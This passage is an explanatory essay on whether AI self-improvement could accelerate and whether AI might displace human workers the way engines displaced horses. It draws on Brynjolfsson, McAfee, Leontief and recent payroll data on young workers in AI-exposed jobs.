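AI could double the pace of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If it took over programming but nothing else, for example, progress might speed up once and then continue steadily. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next generation of AI, using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Improvements fade out if the number is below 1, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time, and keep growing if it is above 1. The paper shows that the number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed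 an acceleration, and that progress can be fast while it is still below 1.

Unlike engines, AI already does some of the design work, and that difference doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. How much it matters depends on how long people keep doing the parts of the work that AI can't.

### Horses and workers

When engines took over heavy work, people could still be paid for mental work. About 40 percent of American workers had farm jobs in 1900 and less than 2 percent did a century later, but the workers no longer needed on farms found other jobs. Horses had only strength and speed to offer. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1983 that the role of people in production would shrink as the role of horses did when farmers bought tractors.

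Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee compared human workers with horses in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). An animal can benefit from new machines for decades before a later one replaces it, as happened to horses in America. The number of horses and mules there grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to over 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread, partly because people needed them to move goods to and from stations. Then the petrol engine replaced them in towns and on farms, and by 1960 only about 3 million remained.

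So far, people have done much better than horses. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, writes that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, mainly because machines made workers more productive. An employer will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines hired more pilots. Machines also created new jobs, and about 60 percent of workers now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

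Brynjolfsson warns that this might not continue if machines could replace people instead of assisting them. Wiener made the same point with the steam shovel. For any job that a machine can do alone,

highest wage worth paying = hourly cost of the machine × (worker's output ÷ machine's output).

If a machine costs $1 an hour and does ten times as much work as a person, no employer gains by paying the person more than 10 cents an hour. But if machines are so scarce that other businesses will pay $300 an hour to use one, the same worker could earn up to $30 an hour. People can therefore keep their jobs even when machines are better at everything, as long as there aren't enough machines to do all the work. Software is easy to copy, so this protection would depend on a shortage of chips, electricity or robots.

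Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them. Chess players still earn a living although any phone can beat them, and crowds still watch sprinters although vehicles are faster. Other people might move to manual jobs, since robots are still poor at tasks like clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. That would reverse the earlier move from physical jobs to mental ones. But if millions of office workers tried to become carers or plumbers, wages in those jobs would probably fall.

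Brynjolfsson and McAfee's main reply to Leontief is that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. A horse gained nothing from the tractor that replaced it, while a person who owns shares in a robot company profits from its robots. Bostrom agrees that people who own capital could become very rich even if nobody earned a wage. But most people own little. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households has about 2.5 percent of household wealth.

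Voters could tax the machines' owners and share out the money, as they already do to pay for pensions. But in *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson doubts that people would keep their political power after employers stopped needing them. Workers can strike because production stops without them, and he argues that economic power tends to bring political power. People whom nobody needed would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they are politically powerful in many countries without doing paid work, but they live among workers who expect to retire too.

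Employment figures don't yet show AI replacing people as widely as engines replaced horses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that, since late 2022, employment had fallen by 13 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. In an August 2026 update, the researchers put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement.

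AI may not have caused all of this gap. Technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which would hurt young programmers in particular, though the researchers tried to allow for problems at individual firms. If AI is the cause, the figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because most employers have changed slowly and most workers have kept their jobs. They also fit the horse comparison, because America had more working horses in 1900 than ever before, and engines replaced most of them only later.
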